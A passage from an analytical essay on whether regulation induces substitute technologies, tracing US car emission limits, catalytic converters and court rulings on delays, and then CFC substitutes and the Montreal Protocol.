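The metal speeds up the reaction without being consumed, so in principle a small amount can clean a car's exhaust for years. But refiners at the time added lead compounds to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and lead in the exhaust ruins the catalyst by coating the metal so that the gases can no longer reach it. In 1957 the carmakers' researchers thought it more practical to develop a catalyst that could withstand lead than to take the lead out of petrol. Eventually, the EPA instead issued rules to make unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974, in time for the 1975 cars.

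Nitrogen oxides need the opposite treatment, because the catalyst has to remove oxygen from them. Carbon monoxide can take up that oxygen, with rhodium as the catalyst:

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

This works only if the exhaust contains very little spare oxygen. If there is too much, the carbon monoxide reacts with it instead of with the nitrogen oxides, and if there is too little, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons get through. A single converter can therefore remove all three pollutants only if the engine's mixture stays very close to about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel.

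No ordinary carburettor could hold the mixture that steady, so the three-way converter needs a sensor that measures oxygen in the exhaust and a small computer that adjusts the fuel supply in response. Cheap electronics became widely available only in the early 1970s, and Dexter dates serious work on the three-way system to the same years.

Without a three-way converter, engineers had to limit nitrogen oxides inside the engine. These gases form at high temperatures, so engineers fed some exhaust back into the cylinders to cool the combustion and delayed the spark. Both measures increased fuel consumption and reduced performance, and these effects worsened as the limits tightened.

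### Catalyst makers and carmakers

Dexter concludes that the core technology came largely from outside the car industry, above all from catalyst makers. Universal Oil Products had started its converter research in 1957, and Engelhard Minerals and Chemicals in 1964. These companies had no other car parts to protect and could gain a very large market, whereas the carmakers had billions of dollars invested in the existing engine.

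Engelhard publicly contradicted its customers. In the spring of 1972, while carmakers were telling the EPA that they could not meet the 1975 limits, Engelhard reported that one of its converters had met them for 25,000 miles and said it saw no reason why the device could not last for 50,000. Later that year it announced a successful 50,000-mile test. Ford had by then agreed to buy up to 60 per cent of its converters from Engelhard, but it objected that the test had used completely lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975, and had not followed the EPA's driving cycle. The objections were reasonable, since both the petrol and the oil made the catalyst last longer.

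Chrysler dropped Engelhard as a supplier. Engelhard's officials told the EPA that this was punishment for speaking up, while Chrysler said it had changed suppliers to save money. Whoever was right, the dispute shows the risk a supplier takes when it tells a regulator that its customers can comply. A regulator who asks only the regulated firms whether a substitute is ready may get a misleading answer, but the suppliers who know better depend on those firms for orders.

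The carmakers did contribute a good deal. One observer in 1975 put General Motors' spending on oxidation converters at about $215 million. Of the patents Lee and colleagues collected for 1970 to 1998, suppliers hold about 1,150 and carmakers about 950. The gap is much narrower than Dexter's account suggests, though the count covers all emission controls, not just catalysts.

Honda designed an engine that didn't need a catalyst. It lit a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which then ignited a much leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder. The fuel burned more completely, so the engine emitted less carbon monoxide and fewer hydrocarbons. In December 1972 the EPA certified that the engine met the original 1975 limits. Ford and Chrysler had bought licences to make it, which weakened their argument that the limits were impossible to meet.

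Honda's engine is good evidence that a performance standard can produce more than one solution. But it had four cylinders, and most American cars were larger. It also burned fuel so efficiently, and therefore so hot, that meeting the strictest nitrogen oxide limit would have required extra devices that might have crippled it.

American carmakers mostly kept their existing engines and added a converter. According to Leventhal, Congress had expected the law to push the industry to research new kinds of engine, but most of the carmakers' research went into converters. The five-year deadline may have encouraged this, since a company can add a device to the exhaust pipe much faster than it can replace the factories that build its engines.

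### One car out of 500

In the spring of 1972 Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors asked for the one-year delay. William Ruckelshaus, who headed the EPA, held hearings and refused. He had test results from 500 cars, 384 run by carmakers and 116 by makers of catalysts and similar devices. Only one car had met the 1975 limits, and none had been driven for 50,000 miles.

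Ruckelshaus therefore had to predict how the cars would perform. His staff took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when a new engine has settled down, and multiplied them by a deterioration factor to estimate its emissions at 50,000 miles. For Ford's hydrocarbons, the EPA used a factor of 0.80, which implies that the exhaust gets cleaner with age, whereas the National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.40 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.32 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor, and so comply, but 1.0 gram under the Academy's, more than twice the limit.

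The prediction for General Motors was weaker still. The company had done little testing of the kind of catalyst the EPA thought best, so the agency took the exhaust of a General Motors car with no converter and calculated how much an Engelhard converter, tested mostly on Fords, would have removed. The EPA's case that the three big carmakers could comply therefore rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

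The companies sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in February 1973. General Motors had argued that technology is "available" only if it exists when the company applies for a delay. Judge Leventhal rejected this, as the Supreme Court of California later did in the paint case. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare a new model for production, and their own engineers had admitted that they could keep improving the technology during that time. The EPA could therefore rely on a prediction, but it had to show that its method was reliable, and it had not done so because it left so many assumptions unexplained. The Academy had also concluded that the technology was not available at the time, although it thought that the larger companies might succeed under certain conditions, such as replacing the catalyst during the car's life.

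Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but not with how the court reached it. He wrote that he did not know enough about deterioration factors to judge whether the EPA's were sound. He would have required the agency to let critics challenge its methods before it decided, so that experts could find the errors. His objection applies to any law that depends on whether a substitute is available, because a judge may be poorly placed to decide that.

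### Two kinds of error

During the hearings George Allen, an EPA enforcement official, explained why he thought the agency should lean towards refusing the delay. Of the two mistakes it could make, he said, "You can correct the one; you probably can't correct the other." If the agency kept the limits and nobody could meet them, the companies could apply again and the agency could give way. If it relaxed the limits and the technology then turned out to work, it could do nothing, because companies would already have planned their cars around the weaker limits.

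Leventhal replied that correcting the second mistake would hurt the wrong company. The EPA could legally stop sales of cars that exceeded the limits, but about one American job in seven depended on the car industry, and he was sure no government would close it down. If one of the big three could not comply in 1974, the agency would probably relax the limits to what the slowest company could meet. Ford, which seemed to be ahead, would by then have equipped its factories for the stricter limits. It would be left selling cars that performed worse than its rivals' because they polluted less, and Leventhal saw no remedy for that.

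He also thought a year's delay would do little harm. The 1974 models already had to emit 80 per cent less hydrocarbons and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. Strict limits might even increase pollution if buyers disliked the new cars and kept their old, dirty ones longer. The court concluded that wrongly refusing a delay was the greater risk, and sent the case back to the EPA.

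Leventhal identifies a flaw in Allen's argument. A company that expects the rule to be relaxed has less reason to invest, as in the earlier model of a firm and a legislature. However, granting the delay rewards the slow firm too. Granting it early has the advantage that the leading firm has not yet paid for its new equipment.

The argument also assumes that complying makes a car worse. In 1973 that was a fair reading of the evidence, but later that year General Motors told Congress that converters would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. Because converters cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, engineers could tune the engine for efficiency again. General Motors, the apparent laggard in the court's example, put converters on all its 1975 models.

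The same court, the D.C. Circuit, was more willing to accept a prediction in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), a case about limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from diesel vehicles. The soot limit for 1985 cars depended on a filter that would trap the soot and burn it off, but no such filter was ready for production. Judge Mikva upheld the limit. Under his test, the agency had to answer any theoretical objections to the device, identify the main steps left in developing it, and give plausible reasons to expect engineers to complete each step in time. He distinguished the 1973 case partly because the diesel makers had years before they had to commit to a design, so the EPA could still change the limit without penalizing the companies that had acted first. Allen's argument is much stronger when the deadline is far away.

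The prediction was wrong about the date. The EPA postponed the soot limit from 1985 to 1987. Mercedes-Benz sold some diesel cars with filters in the mid-1980s, but the filters proved unreliable and didn't become standard equipment on new diesel vehicles until the 2000s.

### A limited start, then more delays

After the 1973 ruling, Ruckelshaus held new hearings and granted the delay, with interim limits for 1975. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) contains the text of his decision. For California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, he set limits that he expected to require a converter on every conventional car. He set looser limits elsewhere, which he expected most models to meet without one. He had also considered requiring converters on all conventional 1975 cars, or setting limits that carmakers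 could meet without any, but rejected both options.

Mass production worried him most. A converter that worked well on a test car could still be far from ready to produce at scale. If every company fitted converters to every model at once, a shortage of parts or a fault in assembly could stop production across the industry. Ford and General Motors had themselves proposed starting with California, and a year of making converters for one state would let manufacturers learn.

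The table shows how the limits changed, in grams per mile. The later figures come from Lee and colleagues.

| Cars | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 national limits | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim 1975 limits, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
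| Interim 1975 limits, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Limits for 1981, as set in 1977 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Limits phased in from 1994 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Even the looser interim limits required cars to emit about 83 per cent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than cars without controls. Carmakers used more converters than Ruckelshaus had expected. General Motors fitted them to all its 1975 models, Chrysler to 75 per cent of its cars, Ford to 70 per cent and American Motors to a third. The converters added about $110 to the price of a car.

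General Motors had commercial reasons for going further than it had to. Its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American carmaker's, and it wanted to recover what it had spent on converters. *Business Week* reported that the company would have used them on some 1975 cars even if Congress had frozen the 1974 limits. The law still mattered, because a converter saved fuel only compared with other ways of meeting the limits, and a car with no limits to meet did not need one.

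Congress and the EPA repeatedly postponed the full limits. In 1974 Congress moved them to 1977. In 1975 the EPA delayed them another year because scientists feared that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulphates, which never happened. In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and it loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0. The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six. National limits did not return to 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides until 1994, eighteen years after the original date.

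Leventhal had expected a single year of flexibility to make the final deadline firmer, because people accept a drastic rule more readily if it has a safety valve. He wrote that his ruling did not support any further delay, but more delays followed, mostly from Congress, which an escape clause cannot bind.

### The three-way converter and the law that needed it

In early 1975 a General Motors vice-president called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California's air regulators announced test results for a Volvo fitted with one. With an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear, the car emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. It met all the original limits for 1976, and it used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos on sale in other states.

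Volvo had contributed fairly little to the technology. Engelhard made the catalyst, and the German company Bosch supplied the oxygen sensor, the electronics and the fuel injection. But Volvo and its Swedish rival Saab had reason to be first. High wages and a strong currency were making their cars expensive in America, and both companies marketed themselves on their engineering. General Motors and Ford had more money for development, but they could also lobby Congress to weaken the law, which a small foreign firm had little hope of doing successfully.

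California's own rules helped by giving companies a large market for three-way converters while the national deadline was slipping. The state's limits for 1977 were much tighter than the national ones. Volvo and Saab first sold cars with the converters there, and Ford and General Motors followed with some of their 1978 models. General Motors then planned to put three-way converters on all its American cars from 1981.

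The Volvo results came out while Congress was considering whether to postpone the strict limits to 1985, and perhaps to drop the nitrogen oxide limit. Dexter thinks the three-way system's success was probably a major reason the national limits stayed as strict as they did. He offers no evidence from the votes, but the timing fits. If he is right, both claims hold for this law. The 1970 limits caused companies to develop the three-way converter, and without a working one Congress might have given up on the limits.

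Congress relaxed the original nitrogen oxide limit a year after the Volvo had beaten it by more than half. The industry had some good arguments for the change. The Volvo had four cylinders, and nobody had yet made the system work on the six- and eight-cylinder engines that most Americans drove. The oxygen sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and the fuel injection cost $150 more than a carburettor. Miners extract about one part rhodium with every nineteen parts platinum, but Volvo's catalyst used about one part to five, so fitting it to every American car could have exhausted the rhodium supply. Legislators did not yet have a substitute that was proven on large cars and ready for mass production.

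### What patents add

Lee and colleagues tested statistically whether the limits led to more invention. They searched American patents by class and by seven keywords such as "catalysts" and "exhausts", then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant patents. This left 2,098 patents on car emission controls that companies had applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and began to fall mid-decade. They stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, then rose again as California and Congress prepared tighter limits.

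To measure how strict the rules were, the researchers used government estimates of how much emission equipment added to the cost of a car. They then compared each year's patents with the previous year's cost, allowing the relationship to differ between seven periods. Higher costs were associated with more patents, from both carmakers and suppliers, in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two laws that required more than existing technology could deliver. The researchers found no such relationship in the 1980s, when Congress added no new requirements.

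The pattern fits the inducement claim, but the statistics are less solid than they look. Lee and colleagues assumed that equipment costs did not change between 1970 and 1972, so the result for the early 1970s depends on very little variation in cost. Equipment cost is also an odd measure of strictness, because a good invention makes it cheaper to comply. And patents began to fall in the mid-1970s, when much tighter limits were still due under the law. The researchers suggest that the delays had weakened the pressure and that companies had already worked out the three-way converter. The first explanation would mean that the delays hurt invention, and the second that they did it little harm.

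A companion paper, Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, raises more doubts. When the researchers estimated a single relationship between cost and emission patents for the whole period, they found nothing significant. They argue that the quiet 1980s hid the effect. This is plausible, but the finding then depends on how the years are divided. They also collected 6,357 patents on car safety and found that these rose and fell at about the same times as the emission patents. Safety rules tightened and loosened on a similar schedule, so regulation could explain both patterns, but so could anything else that affected research across the industry.

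The study also compared six American firms, including Ford and Engelhard, with their foreign competitors to see whether American rules gave American companies an advantage, as Porter would expect. Once the researchers accounted for foreign patenting, the American firms' extra response in the early 1970s was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it was not significant when they averaged costs over three years. The journal version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), describes the American lead as temporary. Since foreign companies had to meet the same limits on the cars they sold in America, a large and lasting gap would have been surprising. The first cars with three-way converters came from Sweden, with German electronics and an American catalyst.

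### Airbags

The carmakers faced another technology-forcing rule at the same time, and it worked much less well. In 1970 the Department of Transportation required cars to protect people in the front seats starting in July 1973, and everyone in the car starting in July 1974, without anyone having to fasten a belt. In practice this meant airbags. General Motors put them in 1,000 Chevrolets for the 1973 model year and began to offer them as an option in 1974. By 1976 it had sold only 10,000, and it soon withdrew them. Regulators had also agreed to accept a device that Ford preferred, which stopped the car from starting until people had buckled up. Airbags came back in 1988, when Chrysler made them standard in its domestic cars.

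Airbags were already on sale in 1974, unlike catalytic converters when Congress passed the Clean Air Act, but that did not make the airbag rule last. Gerard and Lave (2002), whose explanation the companion paper discusses, argue that the difference lay in credibility. The safety regulator could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers had good reason to keep asking for delays. The EPA could grant only limited delays, and carmakers had to persuade Congress to allow longer ones. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats the two technologies as equally ready and ignores how much work carmakers and suppliers still had to do together. Consumer demand also mattered. Few people would pay extra for an airbag in 1974, though many more would by the late 1980s. Carmakers did not have to wait for similar demand for converters, because most new cars were sold only with one.

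## Refrigerants: how far CFC substitutes existed before the Montreal Protocol

Carmakers could meet the American exhaust limits and still sell petrol cars, but manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could not make their product safe, because the chemical itself was harmful. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFCs by 1998, and in 1990 they agreed to stop making and using them. Production and consumption fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade of the treaty.

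Scholars and diplomats disagree about whether substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty produced the substitutes. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, writes that American industry began to accept controls in 1986, "apparently as a result of significant progress in producing safe substitutes". The economist Geoffrey Heal gave a similar account in 2016, and in 2002 the *New York Times* attributed much of the treaty's success to substitutes that were "readily available". Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty had moved industry "in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". His evidence was thin, since he cites only a newspaper and a trade magazine, as Dugoua points out. But Edward Parson's detailed history of the companies (2003) supports him on one important point, that manufacturers had given up work on substitutes several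 years before the negotiations.

### Why CFCs were hard to replace

CFCs began as a safer substitute. Early refrigerators ran on fluids that were poisonous or flammable, and from 1928 manufacturers replaced them with CFCs, which are neither. CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and they react with almost nothing. They were also cheap, so companies later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards.

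Because CFCs are so stable, they drift up intact into the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that they break apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, so ozone loss leads to more skin cancer and cataracts.

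A replacement refrigerant has to boil at about the right temperature, so chemists looked for molecules very like CFCs but with less chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. HFCs contain no chlorine. HCFCs do, but their hydrogen makes most of the molecules break down before they reach the stratosphere.

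CFC substitutes had been known in principle for half a century when governments met in Montreal, with the first patents dating from the 1930s. But for most of them, nobody knew how to make large quantities cheaply, whether they were toxic to people, or how to adapt existing equipment to them.

### The aerosol bans and the abandoned research

In the mid-1970s the United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs, and aerosol cans were the largest use. Before the government acted, American demand for aerosol sprays fell by more than half after heavy news coverage, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its cans. The United States banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols in 1978, as did Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries. By then people could buy a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant instead, at little or no extra cost.

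The aerosol bans seem to have done nothing to advance substitutes for the uses where CFCs were harder to replace. Dugoua finds very few patents or scientific articles from the following years on molecules that might replace CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) puts American producers' loss from the American ban at about 20 per cent of the world market. The ban left them with too many factories, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

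DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, started looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s. It identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. That year, the EPA proposed extending CFC regulation beyond aerosols. DuPont helped organise a trade association to oppose the proposal, which the EPA never adopted.

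The science then became less alarming for a few years. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but its reports of 1982 and 1983 lowered the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), a paper for a United Nations committee, cited measurements showing slight increases in ozone. The new Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation.

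Around 1981 the manufacturers stopped researching substitutes. Parson reports that they expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, a price nobody would pay while CFCs were legal. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, recalled that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

### DuPont changes its position

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted such a fast or large loss. CFC production was also growing again, because refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the decline in aerosol use. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began to calculate how continued growth would affect ozone, and they found significant loss in almost every scenario. One of them and the head of the industry's trade association also believed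 that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

That September DuPont called for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. It explained publicly that by 1980 it had found several compounds suitable for some, but not all, uses of CFCs. Neither the market nor the government had given anyone a reason to commercialise them. The company thought that, with the right incentives, industry could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years, the time needed to test them for toxicity, build factories and redesign equipment.

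Either side of the historical argument could cite this statement, because by its account the substitutes were somewhere between an idea and a working prototype, and further progress depended on regulation. DuPont had a motive to exaggerate the delay, since it wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when the EPA was pressing for ten. But its estimate was about right, as the company brought out its first HFC refrigerants in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*.

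DuPont began its research when it first faced the threat of regulation, stopped when the threat receded, and reviewed and updated the work in 1986, when the threat returned. This sequence is the best evidence in the CFC story for the claim that bans induce substitutes. As with PCBs, the compounds found before the ban do not count against that claim, because DuPont looked for them when a ban seemed likely.

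DuPont could change its mind because it was better placed than most companies facing a ban to profit from it. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, at poor profit margins. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. The substitutes would also be much harder to make, which would keep small competitors out. In terms of the earlier model of a firm and a legislature, DuPont earned too little from the old product for it to be worth defending. But only governments could create a world market for the expensive substitutes. Another purely American rule might have shifted more business to European producers, as the aerosol ban had, so DuPont wanted a treaty.

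### A cheap treaty without cheap substitutes

A theory the economist Scott Barrett developed in 1994 seems to support the claim that bans require substitutes beforehand. Suppose each of ten countries can make a cut in pollution that costs it 5 and is worth 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten make the cut, each pays 5 and gains 10. But a country that leaves the treaty saves 5 and loses only 1. The other nine would still be paying 5 for a gain of 9, so they would carry on without it, and a threat to stop cutting would not be credible. If the cut costs only 0.5, every country will make it with or without a treaty. Barrett concluded that environmental treaties attract many members only when cutting pollution is cheap, which is when they matter least. He considered the Montreal Protocol such a case.

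The American figures fit his theory well. Sunstein cites EPA estimates, in 1985 dollars, that complying with the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, would be $1,373 billion if the country acted alone and $3,575 billion if others joined. These benefits stretch to 2165 and depend on debatable assumptions, but acting alone would be worthwhile even if they were ten times too high. The treaty mattered more in the long run, because the EPA expected half of the ozone layer to be gone by 2100 without controls, and 49 per cent if only the United States acted.

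However, a treaty can be cheap even when substitutes can't compete on price. If a refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18 to a product that sells for hundreds of dollars. No manufacturer would pay the extra $18 voluntarily while its rivals used CFCs, but if they all had to pay it, buyers would barely notice. So Barrett can be right that the treaty was cheap, and Parson can also be right that the substitutes could not compete.

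The $21 billion was also the cost of the 1987 treaty, which required a 50 per cent cut rather than a full phase-out. This was a compromise between the United States, which had proposed a 95 per cent cut, and the European Community, which had proposed a freeze. Companies could make much of the 50 per cent cut by recycling CFCs, leaking less, and replacing them in Europe's spray cans. Replacing them in the last refrigerators and air conditioners would be much harder, as the state of the alternatives in 1987 suggests.

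| Alternative | Main use | Grade of availability in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Pump sprays and roll-ons | Replacing aerosol cans | Produced at scale |
| HCFC-22 | Some refrigeration and air conditioning | Produced at scale, but wider use needed new equipment |
| HFC-134a | Refrigerators and car air conditioners | Known, with a patented process, but not proven in use |
| HCFC-123 and HCFC-141b | Replacing CFC-11 | Known, but without commercial experience |

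Low costs did not guarantee an agreement either. In Benedick's account, the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. Two events unrelated to progress in the laboratory made an agreement more likely. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled members of his administration who opposed strong controls. Britain, the main European opponent, gave up the presidency of the European Community, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead for the Europeans.

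### Patents and articles before and after 1987

Dugoua made the first statistical test of whether the treaty induced research. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted her study in June 2023 and published it in 2025. Her June 2023 manuscript follows 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs around the time of the treaty. Twelve come from an industry-wide environmental assessment of December 1988, and the other two from Benedick's and Parson's books.

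She searched the text of 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name of each of the 14 molecules. HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names. In total, 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles mention at least one of the molecules. The yearly numbers are low and nearly flat until 1987, then climb steeply.

Chemical research might have been growing anyway, so Dugoua needed a comparison. She chose hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but which American law regulates for reasons unrelated to ozone. From these she took the 28 chemicals whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. She also used software that sorts documents by their vocabulary to allow for differences in the subject matter of the patents and articles.

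Before the treaty, each substitute appeared in an average of 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, the annual number rose by about 21 more than it did for the comparison chemicals, an increase of almost 400 per cent. The annual number of scientific articles rose by nearly 13 from an average of 2.2, an increase that Dugoua gives as 500 per cent in her introduction and 576 per cent in her detailed results. The difference from the comparison chemicals becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, a plausible delay for new research.

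These estimates treat each molecule separately, although about 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua therefore also combined the 14 molecules into a single group and counted each document once. She compared this group with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other chemicals that matched the group's record up to 1985. By this method, the treaty added 84 patents and 49 articles a year, increases of 135 and 177 per cent. These smaller estimates are probably a better guide to the amount of new work, because they count a patent that lists six possible refrigerants only once.

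It is harder to say how much of the increase the treaty itself caused. Dugoua's estimates include the effects of everything that affected CFCs but not benzene after 1987, such as the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992, the American law that put them into effect, and the response to new science. In March 1988 an international panel linked CFCs to ozone loss and reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Without the treaty, the United States might well have restricted CFCs on its own, as DuPont expected in 1986. Research in response to that threat would support the inducement claim just as well, but the treaty would not have caused it.

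### Hidden inventions and worried consumers

European officials suspected at the time that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty so that they could sell them. Dugoua tested this using the dates of patent applications. Several companies were working on the same molecules, so any company with a finished but unpatented invention would have rushed to patent it once the treaty had created a market. Applications should then have jumped in the autumn of 1987, but they rose gradually over the next two years. Secrecy would also have been difficult because a chemical company has to test a new solvent or refrigerant with the customers who will use it.

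The test does not rule out a head start. DuPont and its American competitor Allied both applied for patents in the weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed that later inventors cited heavily, and Dialogue Earth counts more than 20 DuPont applications immediately before and after the signing. But both companies filed most of their patents from 1989 onwards. MIT Technology Review reports that DuPont says it spent $500 million developing substitutes in the years after the treaty, which suggests that the work was unfinished when the treaty was signed.

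Public alarm may also have caused the rise in patents, since the ozone hole was famous by 1988. To test this, Dugoua used EPA records of 1,001 requests to use particular substitutes for particular purposes. She identified six molecules that went only into applications consumers never see, such as large industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all six also rose sharply. Patents on molecules in consumer products appeared to rise more, but the difference disappeared once she accounted for the patents' subjects. Her test is good evidence that shoppers were not choosing between refrigerants. It is weaker evidence against pressure on a company's general reputation, which could have led DuPont to replace all its CFCs, including those consumers never saw.

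In the study, 87 per cent of the 566 companies that patented on CFC substitutes after 1987 had never done so before. These newcomers account for 43 per cent of the patents, so the minority with earlier experience produced most of them. The restriction seems to have brought in many new inventors while rewarding those who already knew the chemistry.

Like other patent studies, Dugoua's is weak evidence about the higher grades of availability. Her search also picks up any patent that names one of the molecules, even in passing. The most cited patent in her collection is for an asthma spray that uses HFC-134a, a new use for a molecule that chemists already knew. Most of the work after 1987 similarly adapted known molecules to thousands of products.

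GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by the American government's auditors published 17 months after the treaty, is more direct evidence of how much remained to be done. According to the report, producers were still trying to develop affordable, effective and safe substitutes, and the coming regulation had sped up their work. The substitutes that newspapers later called readily available were not yet on sale for most refrigerators.

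### How a modest cut led to a ban

Dugoua argues that the real achievement came after 1987. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they tightened the rules again and extended them to more chemicals. She explains this as the ratchet described earlier, in which a modest binding limit makes a stricter one achievable.

Suppose governments will accept any step that costs less than 100. Eliminating the first half of CFC use costs 40, and eliminating the second half costs 200 with existing technology. Governments reject a proposal to eliminate all CFC use but agree to eliminate the first half. If research after that agreement lowers the cost of the second half to 80, they can agree to that too. Barrett's original model has no such second stage because its cost of cutting pollution is fixed.

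In Dugoua's account, companies learn by complying, but this cannot fully explain the CFC case. Companies could have met much of the 50 per cent cut through recycling and other easy savings, which would not have taught them how to make HFC-134a. Expectations of a phase-out probably mattered more. An environmental manager at a large electronics company said of the switch from CFCs, "The writing was on the wall." Maxwell and Briscoe point out that even a freeze on production implied an eventual phase-out, because customers in growing industries would not depend on a chemical that might run short.

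The tightening of controls also changed what companies wanted from governments. In March 1988, less than a week after the scientific panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. By 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. A company that has paid for a factory to make substitutes gains from stricter rules and loses if governments delay. Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer whose interests had shaped Britain's opposition to controls, came to support them for similar reasons. In 1992 President Bush announced that the United States would end CFC production by the end of 1995, five years ahead of the London schedule.

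Between 1987 and 1990, the expected cost of a phase-out fell and the evidence of harm became much stronger. The stronger evidence gave governments more reason to accept a phase-out even if it proved expensive. Nobody has separated the effects of these two changes. If a product's dangers are not becoming clearer, a modest first cut might not lead to deeper ones as it did for CFCs.

The ratchet depends on companies believing in the first cut, and trade restrictions helped convince them. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and threatened to restrict trade in goods made with CFCs too. In the ten-country example, a country that saves a net 4 by leaving the treaty will stay if it would also lose trade worth 6. Barrett later argued (1999) that these restrictions solved the treaty's enforcement problem. The restrictions also reassured companies like DuPont, which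 had feared that CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty.

Poorer countries needed a different inducement to join the treaty. They used few CFCs but expected to need more as people bought refrigerators, and India and China objected to paying for damage that richer countries had done. The treaty let poorer countries increase their use for ten years before they had to cut it, and an initial fund of about $400 million helped pay for the change. Without these countries, the ban would have covered most of the CFCs in use in 1987 but much less of the future demand.

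### Substitutes that brought new harms

In its 1989 report, GAO warned of a conflict between replacing CFCs quickly and making sure the replacements were safe. Companies could sell most of the likely substitutes in any quantity, for any use, without an EPA safety review. EPA preferred to ask companies for their toxicity studies, although an earlier voluntary request had brought incomplete data. GAO recommended that EPA use its legal power to demand the studies and require companies to report new uses of existing chemicals before selling them for those uses.

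HCFCs also damaged the ozone layer, but less than CFCs did. HCFC-123, one of the best, has less than 2 per cent of the ozone-depleting effect of CFC-12. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. When environmental groups called for a ban on many HCFCs too, the company replied that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment in substitutes. This was a reasonable concern, since a company has less reason to develop a replacement that it expects governments to ban a few years later. Congress nevertheless limited HCFCs in 1990 and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used.

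HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Tonne for tonne, HFC-134a traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but far less than CFC-12, so replacing CFC-12 with it still helped the climate. DuPont had mentioned the greenhouse effect of CFCs in its 1986 statement, and by the early 1990s some car executives were worried about HFC-134a, which their industry was adopting for air conditioning. Governments are now phasing down HFCs under the Protocol's Kigali Amendment. IGSD's *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) argues that a fast phasedown would cost less than a slow one.

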